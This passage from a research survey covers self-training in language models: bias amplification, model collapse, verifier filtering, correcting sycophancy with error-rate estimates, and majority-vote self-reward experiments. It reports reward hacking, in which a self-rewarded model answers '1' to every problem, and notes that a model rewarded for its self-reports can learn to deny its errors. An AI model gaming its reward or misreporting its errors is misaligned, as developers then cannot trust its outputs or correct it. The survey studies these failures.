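*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to language models, assuming that they pick the most probable hypothesis. It adds an "interaction phase", in which feedback or filtering rules out some hypotheses before the model writes data for the next generation. Its main proposition is that, after enough generations, the chain converges on a single hypothesis, at a peak of the prior among those the filter allows. If the prior most favours agreeing with users and the filter allows it, the model ends up always agreeing.

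This proposition is stronger than Griffiths and Kalish's finding that such learners' hypotheses vary around the prior's peak. The two-rule example contradicts it, since the chain there can settle at 50%. Ren and colleagues assume that each learner sees enough data, but they acknowledge that with very many examples, each learner recovers its predecessor's rule almost perfectly and the chain hardly moves. Their proposition is better read as a tendency than a guarantee.

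Ren and colleagues tested the tendency mostly by putting each generation's output in the next one's prompt, without changing any weights. In one experiment, models had to infer which objects switch on a light. The researchers called one object "screen" and hinted in the instructions that it should be off. They chose eight starting examples that fitted both a rule that had the screen off and one that didn't. With no feedback, the final rules of one version of GPT-3.5 explained an average of 5.6 of the eight examples, and 80% of them had the screen off. When a program checked the proposed rules against the examples, the average rose to 7.4, but the share with the screen off also rose, to 100%. The check didn't reduce the planted bias in any of the four models tested, because a biased rule could pass it.

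A filter can hold back a bias that it targets. In another experiment, models invented acronyms and drifted towards ones that were common words. When 10 of the 20 starting examples were common words, the share of common words rose to 96% without a filter, but it stayed at 50% when only uncommon words could go into the next prompt. Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with repeated rounds of DPO and found that its growing preference for long answers weakened when they told the judge to prefer concise ones.

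Several of their assumptions are doubtful for trained networks, as they discuss in an appendix:

- The theory gives every learner the same prior. This roughly holds for loops that restart from the original model, as STaR does. When each round continues from the last round's weights, as in self-rewarding models, the prior itself changes.
- Developers usually stop training before the model has fully fitted the data, so the update is not Bayesian.
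- The theory treats the filter as ruling hypotheses in or out, whereas most real filters rank individual answers.

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that ignoring the difference can turn iterated learning into a process of forgetting. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) describe the link between the two as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. In their fine-tuning experiments, one measure of linguistic structure first rose and then fell, which steady amplification of a prior wouldn't predict.

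### Model collapse

A learner can forget even if it has no preferences. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses the rare content in the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety left and little resemblance to the original data.

The simplest case is a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. If a phrase appears in 0.1% of a model's outputs and the next model trains on 1,000 of them, the chance that none contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The phrase is then gone for good, because no later model will train on it. Common content lasts much longer, but eventually only one output remains. With M samples per generation, the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ shrinks on average by a fraction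 1/M each generation, so it takes about 69 generations to halve with 100 samples and about 6,900 with 10,000.

The probability that a particular output is the last one left equals its share of the original distribution. If the sycophantic model answers "Sydney" in 60% of samples, sampling error alone gives "Sydney" a 60% chance of becoming the only answer and "Canberra" a 40% chance. Across many such questions, the expected error rate stays at 60%, so sampling error reduces variety without increasing the bias on average. The bias does become harder to remove, because for every question that ends on the wrong answer, the model no longer produces a right one for a filter to find.

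Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a series of models that each fit a bell curve to the previous model's samples. If the number of samples stays fixed, the curve's width shrinks to zero while its centre wanders, and its expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

Shumailov and colleagues include two other sources of error in their account of collapse, besides random sampling error. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, or the training method may favour some solutions over others. Both can bias the model in the same direction in every generation, so they resemble the prior in iterated learning more than they resemble sampling error.

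Their language experiment doesn't cleanly separate these causes either. They repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on text generated by the previous model. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would probably never have produced. They generated the text with beam search, which searches for likely continuations instead of drawing them at random. Beam search favours likely text in every generation, as sharpening does, so sampling error can't be the whole explanation.

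### Keeping the original data

The collapse theorems assume that each generation's data replace the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers instead add the synthetic data to the real data and train each new model on everything so far.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average. The first uses M real measurements, and each later model adds M synthetic ones drawn around its predecessor's estimate, always with the same spread. If new data replace old data, the expected squared error after n models is n times that of the first. If the data accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the total, so its sampling error contributes 1/n² as much. The expected squared error is then

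1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times that of the first model, which never exceeds about 1.64. The synthetic data still do some harm here, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to the gradual loss of information about the real distribution. Keeping the original data preserves that information, and adding new real data in every round can supply more.

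Bias is harder to contain. Suppose each model also adds an upward bias of 1 unit to its synthetic data. If new data replace old data, the hundredth model is off by 99 units. If the data accumulate, it is off by about 4.2 units, and the error keeps growing logarithmically. If 10% of the data in every round are real and the rest come from the latest model, the error levels off at 9 units. So real data can slow or limit a bias without removing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list the amplification of artifacts from earlier models as a separate phenomenon from the unlimited growth in error that they studied.

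### Filtering with a verifier

Developers usually discard the worst of a model's output before training on the rest. The theory of these filtered loops gives different results for noise and for bias.

An analysis by Feng and colleagues, first released in 2024, covers random errors. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a study of a two-class problem with randomly flipped labels, in which performance switches abruptly from complete failure to perfect accuracy. Such a sharp threshold is possible because the errors are random. In the previous section's example, the accurate grader raised the share of right answers from 40% to about 52%. If those answers were labels with random errors, a simple classifier with enough data could learn the correct rule from that small majority, because the errors would cancel out. The errors wouldn't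 cancel out if the wrong labels all followed a rule of their own.

A biased grader's effect builds up over repeated rounds. The flattery-biased grader from the same example passes wrong answers 1.6 times as often as right ones. If each new model reproduces the surviving answers, the odds of a wrong answer are multiplied by 1.6 every round, and the share of right answers falls from 40% to about 6% after five rounds. With the accurate grader, that share would rise to about 87%. In both cases the less favoured answers disappear, so the answers become less varied even when the loop corrects the bias. Yi and colleagues cite a more general result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward moves a model towards producing only those with the highest reward.

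Yi and colleagues' theory allows for a verifier that is partly right. A model estimates the coefficients in a linear equation, starting from a small set of real data. In each round it generates synthetic data, and the verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the value predicted by the verifier's own estimate of the coefficients. Yi and colleagues call this estimate the verifier's knowledge centre. Its distance from the true coefficients is the verifier's bias.

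One round of filtering has two effects. It makes the model's estimate less variable, because the verifier rejects the more extreme data, and it moves the estimate towards the verifier's centre. Yi and colleagues prove that the model improves if the first effect outweighs any bias introduced by the second, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and plenty of synthetic data. For the long run, they prove that the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's centre after k rounds is at most

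ρ²ᵏ · (expected squared distance at the start) + a term for sampling error

where ρ is less than 1. The first term shrinks towards zero. The second does too if the number of accepted samples keeps growing, so the model converges to the verifier's centre, errors included. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Such a loop can improve a model and then make it worse. Suppose the true value of a coefficient is 2, the verifier's centre is 2.2 and the model starts at 1.6. If each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to the centre, the estimates are 1.78, 1.91, 1.99, 2.06, 2.10 and so on, approaching 2.2. The third estimate is almost exactly right, but the developer can't tell when to stop without an outside check. The final error of 0.2 is still smaller than the initial 0.4. If the centre were 2.6, the final error would be 0.6, and the model would end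 up worse than it began.

Experiments by Yi and colleagues are consistent with this theory. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, and in each round kept the 10% of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. After 40 rounds it scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Weaker verifiers led to smaller gains or to decline. Even the strong verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of images that were harder for the generator to make, so the filter that prevented collapse also removed some variety.

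That verifier had seen real images that the generator hadn't. In self-training the verifier is the model itself, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the same equations suggest what would happen. If the verifier's centre is always the model's current estimate, the filter removes equal amounts of data on either side. This leaves the average unchanged, so the loop doesn't pull the estimate in any direction, and sampling error makes it wander. Filtering can help only if the model's judgement is closer to the truth than its answers are, which can happen when its answers don't reflect everything it has learned. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, the centre is fixed again, and the loop will pull the model towards that copy's judgement. If the copy favours flattery, starting the model from more accurate answers will only delay its convergence on flattery.

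## Theory of what a self-model must supply to correct a bias

A developer who knew how strongly a judge model favours flattery could correct for it, much as someone allows for a clock that runs ten minutes fast. If nobody has measured this bias from outside, the model's self-model might supply that knowledge.

### The case for self-models

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which they divide into three parts. Metacognitive knowledge covers a system's own abilities, the demands of a task and the available ways of learning. Planning uses this knowledge to decide what to learn and how. Evaluation tracks whether the learning is working and revises the plan. A sycophantic model with all three would identify its tendency to give in to mistaken users, practise on conversations with them,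 and check whether it gives in less often without contradicting users who are right.

In most current systems, people do this work in advance. STaR's designers, for example, decided that the model would train on reasoning that reached the known answer. The model never assesses its own abilities or changes the procedure. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. They expect such fixed procedures to fail when a system moves to tasks its designers didn't plan for, or when its abilities outgrow the procedure. As an example of the second problem, they cite Song and colleagues' work on the generation-verification gap.

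With intrinsic metacognition, the system would revise the procedure itself. Liu and van der Schaar's most relevant example is Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft. It keeps track of its skills and chooses what to practise next, and it outperformed agents that followed a curriculum written by experts. But choosing a skill to practise is probably easier than recognising a bias, because a missing skill makes a task fail, while a model can rate its own biased answer as correct.

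Some alignment researchers make a similar case by comparing models with people. People catch some of the many mistakes in their first guesses through habits such as double-checking an important calculation. These habits become automatic with practice, so people rarely notice or write about them, and models that learn from text may pick them up poorly. On this view, better habits would reduce sycophancy and other plausible-sounding errors. They could also make a model's conduct more consistent, because it would more often notice when an action conflicts with most of its training.

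The same habits would make models more capable in general, which would speed up progress towards AI that improves itself. They would also help a model with bad aims pursue them more consistently. Supporters of the argument acknowledge both risks but think the benefits probably outweigh them.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to bias in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone can't solve, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and seeking other perspectives. They argue that a wise AI would look for gaps in its training data, perhaps ask for more data, work out how a bias arose and correct for it. They doubt that ordinary training produces this ability, because it rewards a model's outputs and not the reasoning behind them. A model trained this way could learn to imitate a wise person's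 decisions without being able to check the decisions it makes.

### Correcting for known error rates

None of these proposals specifies how accurate the self-knowledge has to be. The theory of learning from noisy labels, which covers how to train a classifier when some of the labels are wrong, is more exact. Its "noise" includes errors biased in one direction.

Suppose the sycophantic model judges whether 1,000 claims made by users are true. It says yes to 90% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, and it says yes 65% of the time overall. The overall rate is a mixture of the other two:

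overall yes rate = true share × true-yes rate + (1 − true share) × false-yes rate

Solving for the share of claims that are true gives

true share = (overall yes rate − false-yes rate) / (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

which here is (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.50. Half of the claims are true, although the model accepted 65% of them. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers.

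A model with accurate estimates of both its yes rates could make this correction without seeing the right answer to any of the 1,000 claims. But if it estimated its false-yes rate at 20%, the formula would give (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 0.64. This would remove almost none of the bias, even though the self-model correctly indicated that a bias existed.

The correction repairs the rate but not the individual answers:

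| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| False claims | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Total | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |

From the error rates, the developer can work out that about 200 of the 650 yeses are wrong, but not which ones. A yes is right 69% of the time and a no 86%. If the developer knows nothing else about a claim, the model's answer is still the best guess, so accuracy stays at 75%.

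Training on many such answers can do more, because a classifier also sees the claims themselves. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust the loss, the penalty that training minimises, so that the wrong labels cancel out on average. With the error rates above, the adjusted penalties are

- for a claim labelled yes: 1.2 × loss(yes) − 0.2 × loss(no)
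- for a claim labelled no: 1.8 × loss(no) − 0.8 × loss(yes)

where loss(yes) is the ordinary penalty if the right label is yes. A true claim gets a yes label 90% of the time and a no label 10% of the time, so its average penalty is

0.9 × [1.2 × loss(yes) − 0.2 × loss(no)] + 0.1 × [1.8 × loss(no) − 0.8 × loss(yes)] = loss(yes)

This equals the penalty that a correct label would give, and the same holds for false claims. With enough data, the classifier learns roughly what it would have learned from correct labels, so it can be right about claims that the model got wrong. The method works only if the model answers yes more often to true claims than to false ones.

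*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended this to neural networks and to more than two classes. In its more successful version, the network predicts the true class, and the method uses the known error rates to convert this into a prediction of the label. Suppose 60% of handwritten 3s carry the label "8". If the network is certain that an image shows a 3, the converted prediction is 40% "3" and 60% "8". This matches the data, so training doesn't push the network towards calling the image an 8.

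They tested the method by giving 60% of the images in certain classes the label of a similar class. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Images | Correct labels | Wrong labels, no correction | Corrected with true error rates | Corrected with estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 57.6% | 84.5% | 74.8% |
| CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

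With the true error rates, the correction recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, even though most labels in the affected classes were wrong and a majority vote would have picked the wrong class. With rates that Patrini and colleagues estimated from the faulty labels, it recovered much less, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse than no correction. A self-model with accurate error rates would therefore be very valuable for correcting bias, but a model may not be able to work out those rates from its own answers.

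### Why a model's answers don't reveal its error rates

The formula for the true share has three unknowns: the true share itself, the true-yes rate and the false-yes rate. The model's answers supply only the overall yes rate. The sycophantic model says yes to 65% of claims when half of them are true, but a perfect model would also say yes to 65% of claims if 65% of them were true. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of the yes rate but doesn't show which explanation is right.

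Breaking the claims down by topic doesn't reveal the model's error rates. Suppose the model says yes to 90% of claims about geography and 40% of claims about medicine. The geography claims might all be true and the medical ones all false, in which case the model says yes to 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Or the model might always be right, with 90% of the geography claims and 40% of the medical ones being true. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the general problem that many combinations of error rates and true answers fit the same labels.

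Anchor cases, whose right answers are certain, can show which explanation is right. If a doctor confirms that all the medical claims are false, the model's false-yes rate on them must be 40%. Patrini and colleagues prove that the faulty labels are enough to recover the error rates if every class has some anchors and a classifier predicts the faulty labels accurately. Their method finds the anchors without human help by taking, for each class, the examples that a classifier trained on the faulty labels most confidently assigns to it.

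That shortcut is risky for a model studying its own bias. The sycophantic model may be most confident about a false claim when the user insists on it, and the method would then treat the claim as certainly true.

de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, relax the requirement by using groups of cases that come mostly from one class. But if even the purest groups contain some cases from other classes, their guarantee includes an error that more data cannot remove.

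Human labels are a more direct source of anchors. Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have also graded. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and about 200 graded answers are enough to narrow the confidence interval for the true share of right answers to ten percentage points.

### Five requirements

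For a self-model to correct a bias during self-training, it has to meet five conditions:

1. It gives the direction and size of the error.
2. It is at least partly independent of the bias it describes.
3. It includes enough about the cause to choose a remedy.
4. It stays accurate after each update.
5. The model has a reason to report it truthfully.

Knowing the direction of a bias is enough to write paired prompts like the ones about Sydney and Canberra. Correcting a rate also requires knowing the size of the bias, as the estimate of 0.64 shows, and that size must be accurate for each kind of case.

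Suppose the 40% false-yes rate averages 10% on claims users ask about and 70% on claims they endorse. If the two kinds are equally common and half of each are true, the model says yes to 50% of the claims users ask about and 80% of those they endorse. Correcting both figures with the average rate gives estimates that 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second are true. The overall estimate is still correct at 50%, but the model is now far too sceptical of claims users ask about and as sycophantic as before about claims they endorse.

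*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that when error rates vary from case to case, nobody can recover them from noisy labels without further assumptions. Assuming a single rate for each class often works in practice, according to de Juan and colleagues. This assumption suits sycophancy poorly because sycophancy depends on the user's opinion as well as on the right answer.

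The model must estimate its error rates independently of the bias it is correcting. If it grades its own answers and is just as sycophantic when grading, it will find no mistakes. It will then put its true-yes rate at 100% and its false-yes rate at zero, and the formula will return the uncorrected 65%.

*SIMIT* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, offers a way to measure this dependence. It compares how often a training signal is wrong on questions that the model originally got wrong and on questions that it got right:

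δ = P(signal wrong | model wrong) − P(signal wrong | model right)

δ is 1 if the signal repeats the model's answers and 0 if its errors are unrelated to the model's. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and the signal is wrong on 20. If the errors are unrelated, the signal is wrong on about 8 of the model's 40 mistakes and right on the other 32. If all 20 of the signal's errors fall among the model's mistakes, δ is 0.5 and the signal is right on only 20 of the 40.

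The method in *SIMIT* produces its training signal separately from the model's predictions. On questions the model initially got wrong, this signal was right more often than wrong, while the signals from all the baseline methods were wrong more often than right. So a system can generate a partly independent signal for itself, at least on this kind of task. The researchers needed a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, to find out that the method had worked.

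A self-model must identify the cause of a bias, because the right correction depends on it. Two models can wrongly answer yes at the same rate for different reasons. One may lack the facts and need training on them, while the other has them but agrees with the user anyway, so it needs training on disagreeing. The fault could also lie in the grading prompt, in which case the effect of training on new examples might not last, because the next round of grading would reward flattery again.

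Noticing an error is not enough to fix it. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into models' reasoning and trained the models to recognise and correct them. Even when a model caught its own mistake, it often repeated it. The training also worked less well on the models' natural mistakes than on artificial ones. A model's explanation of its error may not help either, since *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that such explanations can fail to match the model's accuracy and confidence in other sessions.

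There is some evidence that a diagnosis can lead to a useful remedy. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed one of its failures and edited its own weights, which raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 new problems. That figure is overall accuracy, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular bias.

A self-model must remain accurate after each update to the model. Suppose a round of training lowers the sycophantic model's false-yes rate from 40% to 20%. If half of the claims are true, it now says yes 55% of the time. With the old rate of 40%, the formula puts the true share at (0.55 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.30, below the actual 0.50. Although training made the model less prone to agree with false claims, correcting its answers with the outdated rate makes it too sceptical.

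A judge's error rates can change with the model it grades, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The difference between its true-yes and false-yes rates was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models in one comparison, the correction ranked the worse model above the better one with high confidence. Self-training produces a new model in every round, so a frozen judge's error rates may need to be measured again each time. Mistakes in these rates distort the corrected result more when the true-yes and false-yes rates are close together, because the correction formula divides by their difference.

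**A reason to report truthfully.** If the training reward depends on what a model reports about itself, the model may learn to report whatever earns a high reward. For example, a training loop that rewards stated confidence also rewards the model for denying its errors.

A developer can reward accurate reports instead. Suppose the model states a probability r that its answer is wrong, and the penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is wrong and r² if it is right. If 40% of the model's answers are wrong and it can't tell which, it minimizes its average penalty by reporting 0.4 each time. That average is 0.24, compared with 0.40 if it always reports zero. But applying this penalty requires knowing which answers were wrong. If the model itself judges that, it can avoid the penalty by marking every answer right and always reporting zero.

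Johnson and colleagues suggest a related approach for reasoning, in which a model earns a reward only if both its answer and the strategy it describes are right. This also requires someone to judge what the right strategy was. With either approach, unreliable outside checks make the incentive unreliable.

### Whether an outside record would work as well

If a self-model needs many outside checks, a developer could use those checks to record the model's errors and correct for them without a self-model. An outside record doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the model can't improve its reward by misreporting its errors. This objection is convincing for a known bias on a task that changes little, since a few hundred labels may be enough to measure the error rates.

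A defender of Liu and van der Schaar's view could reply that fixed outside procedures don't keep up with a changing system. A record of errors describes an earlier version of the model, so the developer may have to collect new labels for every bias and every kind of case after each round. The record also covers only the errors that someone thought to look for. A model with good self-knowledge could recognise that an unfamiliar question has the features that misled it before, such as a confident user with a mistaken opinion.

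This reply shows that self-models could be useful, but not that they stay accurate longer than outside records. Liu and van der Schaar accept that a system's ability to assess itself may become inadequate as the system changes. They call the evidence from their case studies preliminary and warn that a system in full control of its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They favour sharing the work between people and the system, for example by having people set the goals and limits while the system manages its learning within them.

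A developer can use a model's self-model to choose where most of the outside checks go. Suppose 500 of the model's 10,000 answers are wrong, and the developer can check only 200. A random sample would contain about 10 wrong answers. If the model flags 1,000 answers as doubtful, and 300 of those are wrong, checking 200 of the flagged answers would find about 60. The self-model doesn't need exact error rates for this, and the checks show how often its flags are right.

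The developer should still check some unflagged answers at random. In this example, the unflagged answers contain the other 200 errors, and if the self-model shares the model's bias, those are the errors the bias causes.

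## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Many experiments on self-training use mathematics problems, because it is easy to tell whether two answers match. The model answers each problem several times, and training rewards it for giving its own most common answer. Researchers use the correct answers only to measure the result.

### Majority voting as a reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version self-rewarded training. Each step works as follows:

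1. The model writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems.
2. The most common final answer to each problem becomes its pseudo-label.
3. An answer that matches the pseudo-label earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The updated model then writes and labels the next batch of answers, so its pseudo-labels can change during training.

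The update scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward of the other 31. If the sycophantic model says "Sydney" in 19 of 32 samples, each "Sydney" scores 1 − 18/31, or about 0.42, and each "Canberra" scores 0 − 19/31, or about −0.61. Training therefore makes "Sydney" more probable. Once all 32 samples say "Sydney", every answer scores 1 − 31/31 = 0, and training on the question no longer changes the model.

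Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight mathematics model, on three sets of problems. One had 12,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection, and another had 919 from past years of AIME, an American school competition. The third, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems, mostly from a website where people train for competitions. For comparison, they also trained the model with rewards for correct answers. They tested all the resulting models on other competition problems.

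At its peak, self-rewarded training roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on MATH, AIME and DAPO. On MATH and AIME, it worked about as well as training on correct answers. On DAPO, it kept pace at first, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that training on correct answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. Accuracy also fell sharply on MATH after more than two passes through the problems, and on DAPO with a larger model.

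### Why the model ends up answering "1"

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer "1". Its self-reward had jumped at about the time its test accuracy fell. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse in voting-based training. Accuracy improved at first, then fell sharply as the model began giving the same final answer to entire batches of problems.

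Always giving the same answer is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developer wanted. The average self-reward is the share of the model's answers that match its own majority answer to each problem. If a model agrees with itself 90% of the time on the easier half of the problems and 40% on the harder half, its average reward is 0.65. A model that always answers "1" gets the maximum reward of 1.0. If the reward depended on correct answers, always answering "1" would earn a reward only on problems whose answer is 1.

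In the ten-question example, the model kept its right answers and became certain of its wrong ones, because the example assumed that training on one question didn't affect the others. A real model that collapses loses its right answers too, because one habit can raise agreement on every problem at once. A developer who tests the model will easily notice a collapse, but the errors in the ten-question example are harder to spot.

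### Other rewards and settings

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, investigated whether a different self-reward or better settings would prevent the decline. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on DAPO with majority voting and with four rewards based on the model's confidence. Accuracy typically rose and then fell, but the failures differed:

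- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, as it had in some of Huang and colleagues' experiments.
- Two rewards for low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.
- Majority voting and "self-certainty", which rewards the model for concentrating its probability on a few possible next words, declined more slowly. Self-certainty was the most stable, but in some settings it hardly improved the model.

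He and colleagues also varied four training settings. With majority voting, a penalty for moving away from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Larger votes made matters worse. With 32 answers per problem the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, but with eight or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues' explanation is that a larger vote gives a stronger push towards the majority answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that shows what a larger vote does to the labels. For a question with two possible answers,

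P(the vote is wrong) = B + (1 − 2B) · V

B is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the sampled vote misses the most common answer. Taking more samples shrinks V towards zero but leaves B unchanged, so a larger vote only makes "Sydney" look more secure. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can generally determine B without outside supervision.

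### What happens to individual problems

To see whether training corrects errors, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the model's default answer was wrong, but the sample that earned the highest reward was usually right. That fits Huang and colleagues' account, in which self-training brings out knowledge the model already has.

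He and colleagues then trained the model on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Training strengthened these errors, yet the model began to answer two other problems correctly. The same two problems had improved in the first experiment. The model's highest-confidence answers to them already tended to be correct, so becoming more decisive in general was enough for it to start giving those answers. Two problems chosen this way can't show how common the effect is.

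A larger experiment, which gives better evidence, used 32 DAPO problems for which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the pseudo-labels was correct, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems had risen. A developer who saw only those test results might conclude that the labels were good. Some of the gain may be unrelated to mathematical judgement. He and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that attributes early gains from such training to learning the required answer format.

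Training on several problems together can also move a model towards answers that originally lost the vote. He et al. report an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, a vote over 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. After training, single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model certain of its original majority answers, accuracy would have been about 50.8%. The difference equals about five of the 30 problems, so on some problems the model must have moved towards an answer that was not its original majority choice.

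This is the best evidence here that rewarding agreement can correct errors. In the 25-problem experiment, the model trained on one problem at a time, so learning on one couldn't help with another. Its earlier training data may also have included some of the AIME problems, and the new training may have helped it recall the answers. He and colleagues acknowledge this concern and tested several families of models partly because of it.

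### Predicting which models will gain

He and colleagues argue that rewarding agreement works when a model tends to be more confident in its correct answers. They measure this by training a model until it collapses. Their "model collapse step" is the point at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of answers whose self-reward equals the reward they would have received if checked against the correct answer.

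Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Time to collapse therefore predicts how well a model will learn from an outside check, which may not be the same as how much it will gain from self-training. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The test used 1.19 billion tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 6.66 billion for full training on correct answers.

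He and colleagues say that this test needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy requires them. A developer without an answer key could watch for a sudden drop in the number of different final answers, which Ye and colleagues found at the time of collapse. This would detect the habit of answering "1", but not a model that gives a different wrong answer to each problem.

How soon a model collapsed depended heavily on its prior training. One Llama model collapsed by step 40, while a version fine-tuned on example responses lasted longer. Larger models tended to collapse sooner than smaller ones from the same family, and He and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more sensitive to errors in the reward.

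### Models that judge their own logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) used Knights and Knaves puzzles, partly to reduce the risk that models had memorised the answers. Everyone in these puzzles is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she can't be a knight, so she is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, and Bob must be a knight. Each puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

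Instead of voting, the models judged their own solutions. Each model from Google's Gemma 3 family wrote eight solutions to a puzzle and judged each one 16 times. Solutions that it approved often enough became the chosen answers for DPO, and solutions that it rejected often enough became the rejected ones. In a second method, the model criticised and revised a solution until it approved of the result, and then trained to prefer the approved version over the rejected one before it. All the models trained on puzzles with two or three people. These are their accuracies on puzzles with two to eight:

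| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained on own verdicts | Trained on own revisions | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model got 87% of the available gain from its own revisions, and the smallest got none. The verdicts column slightly overstates the results because it shows the best of four approval thresholds. The other three made the smallest model worse.

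The middle model gained less from later rounds than from the first. Three rounds of training on its own verdicts brought it to 44.1%, and a final round with correct answers could take it above 53%. Over the three self-trained rounds, its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so it had mostly become more likely to give solutions it could already find.

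In a sample of 100 solutions from the middle model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong solutions but spoiled 12 right ones. For the smallest model, revision spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected. If a model wrongly rejects a right solution and then approves a wrong revision, training on the pair teaches it to prefer the wrong one.

However, training improved the middle model's judgement. Qi and colleagues gave it 50 right and 50 wrong solutions. At first it approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a solution was right. After one round of training on its own verdicts, without any outside check, it approved 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The sample is small, but the test directly measures a judge's bias before and after self-training.

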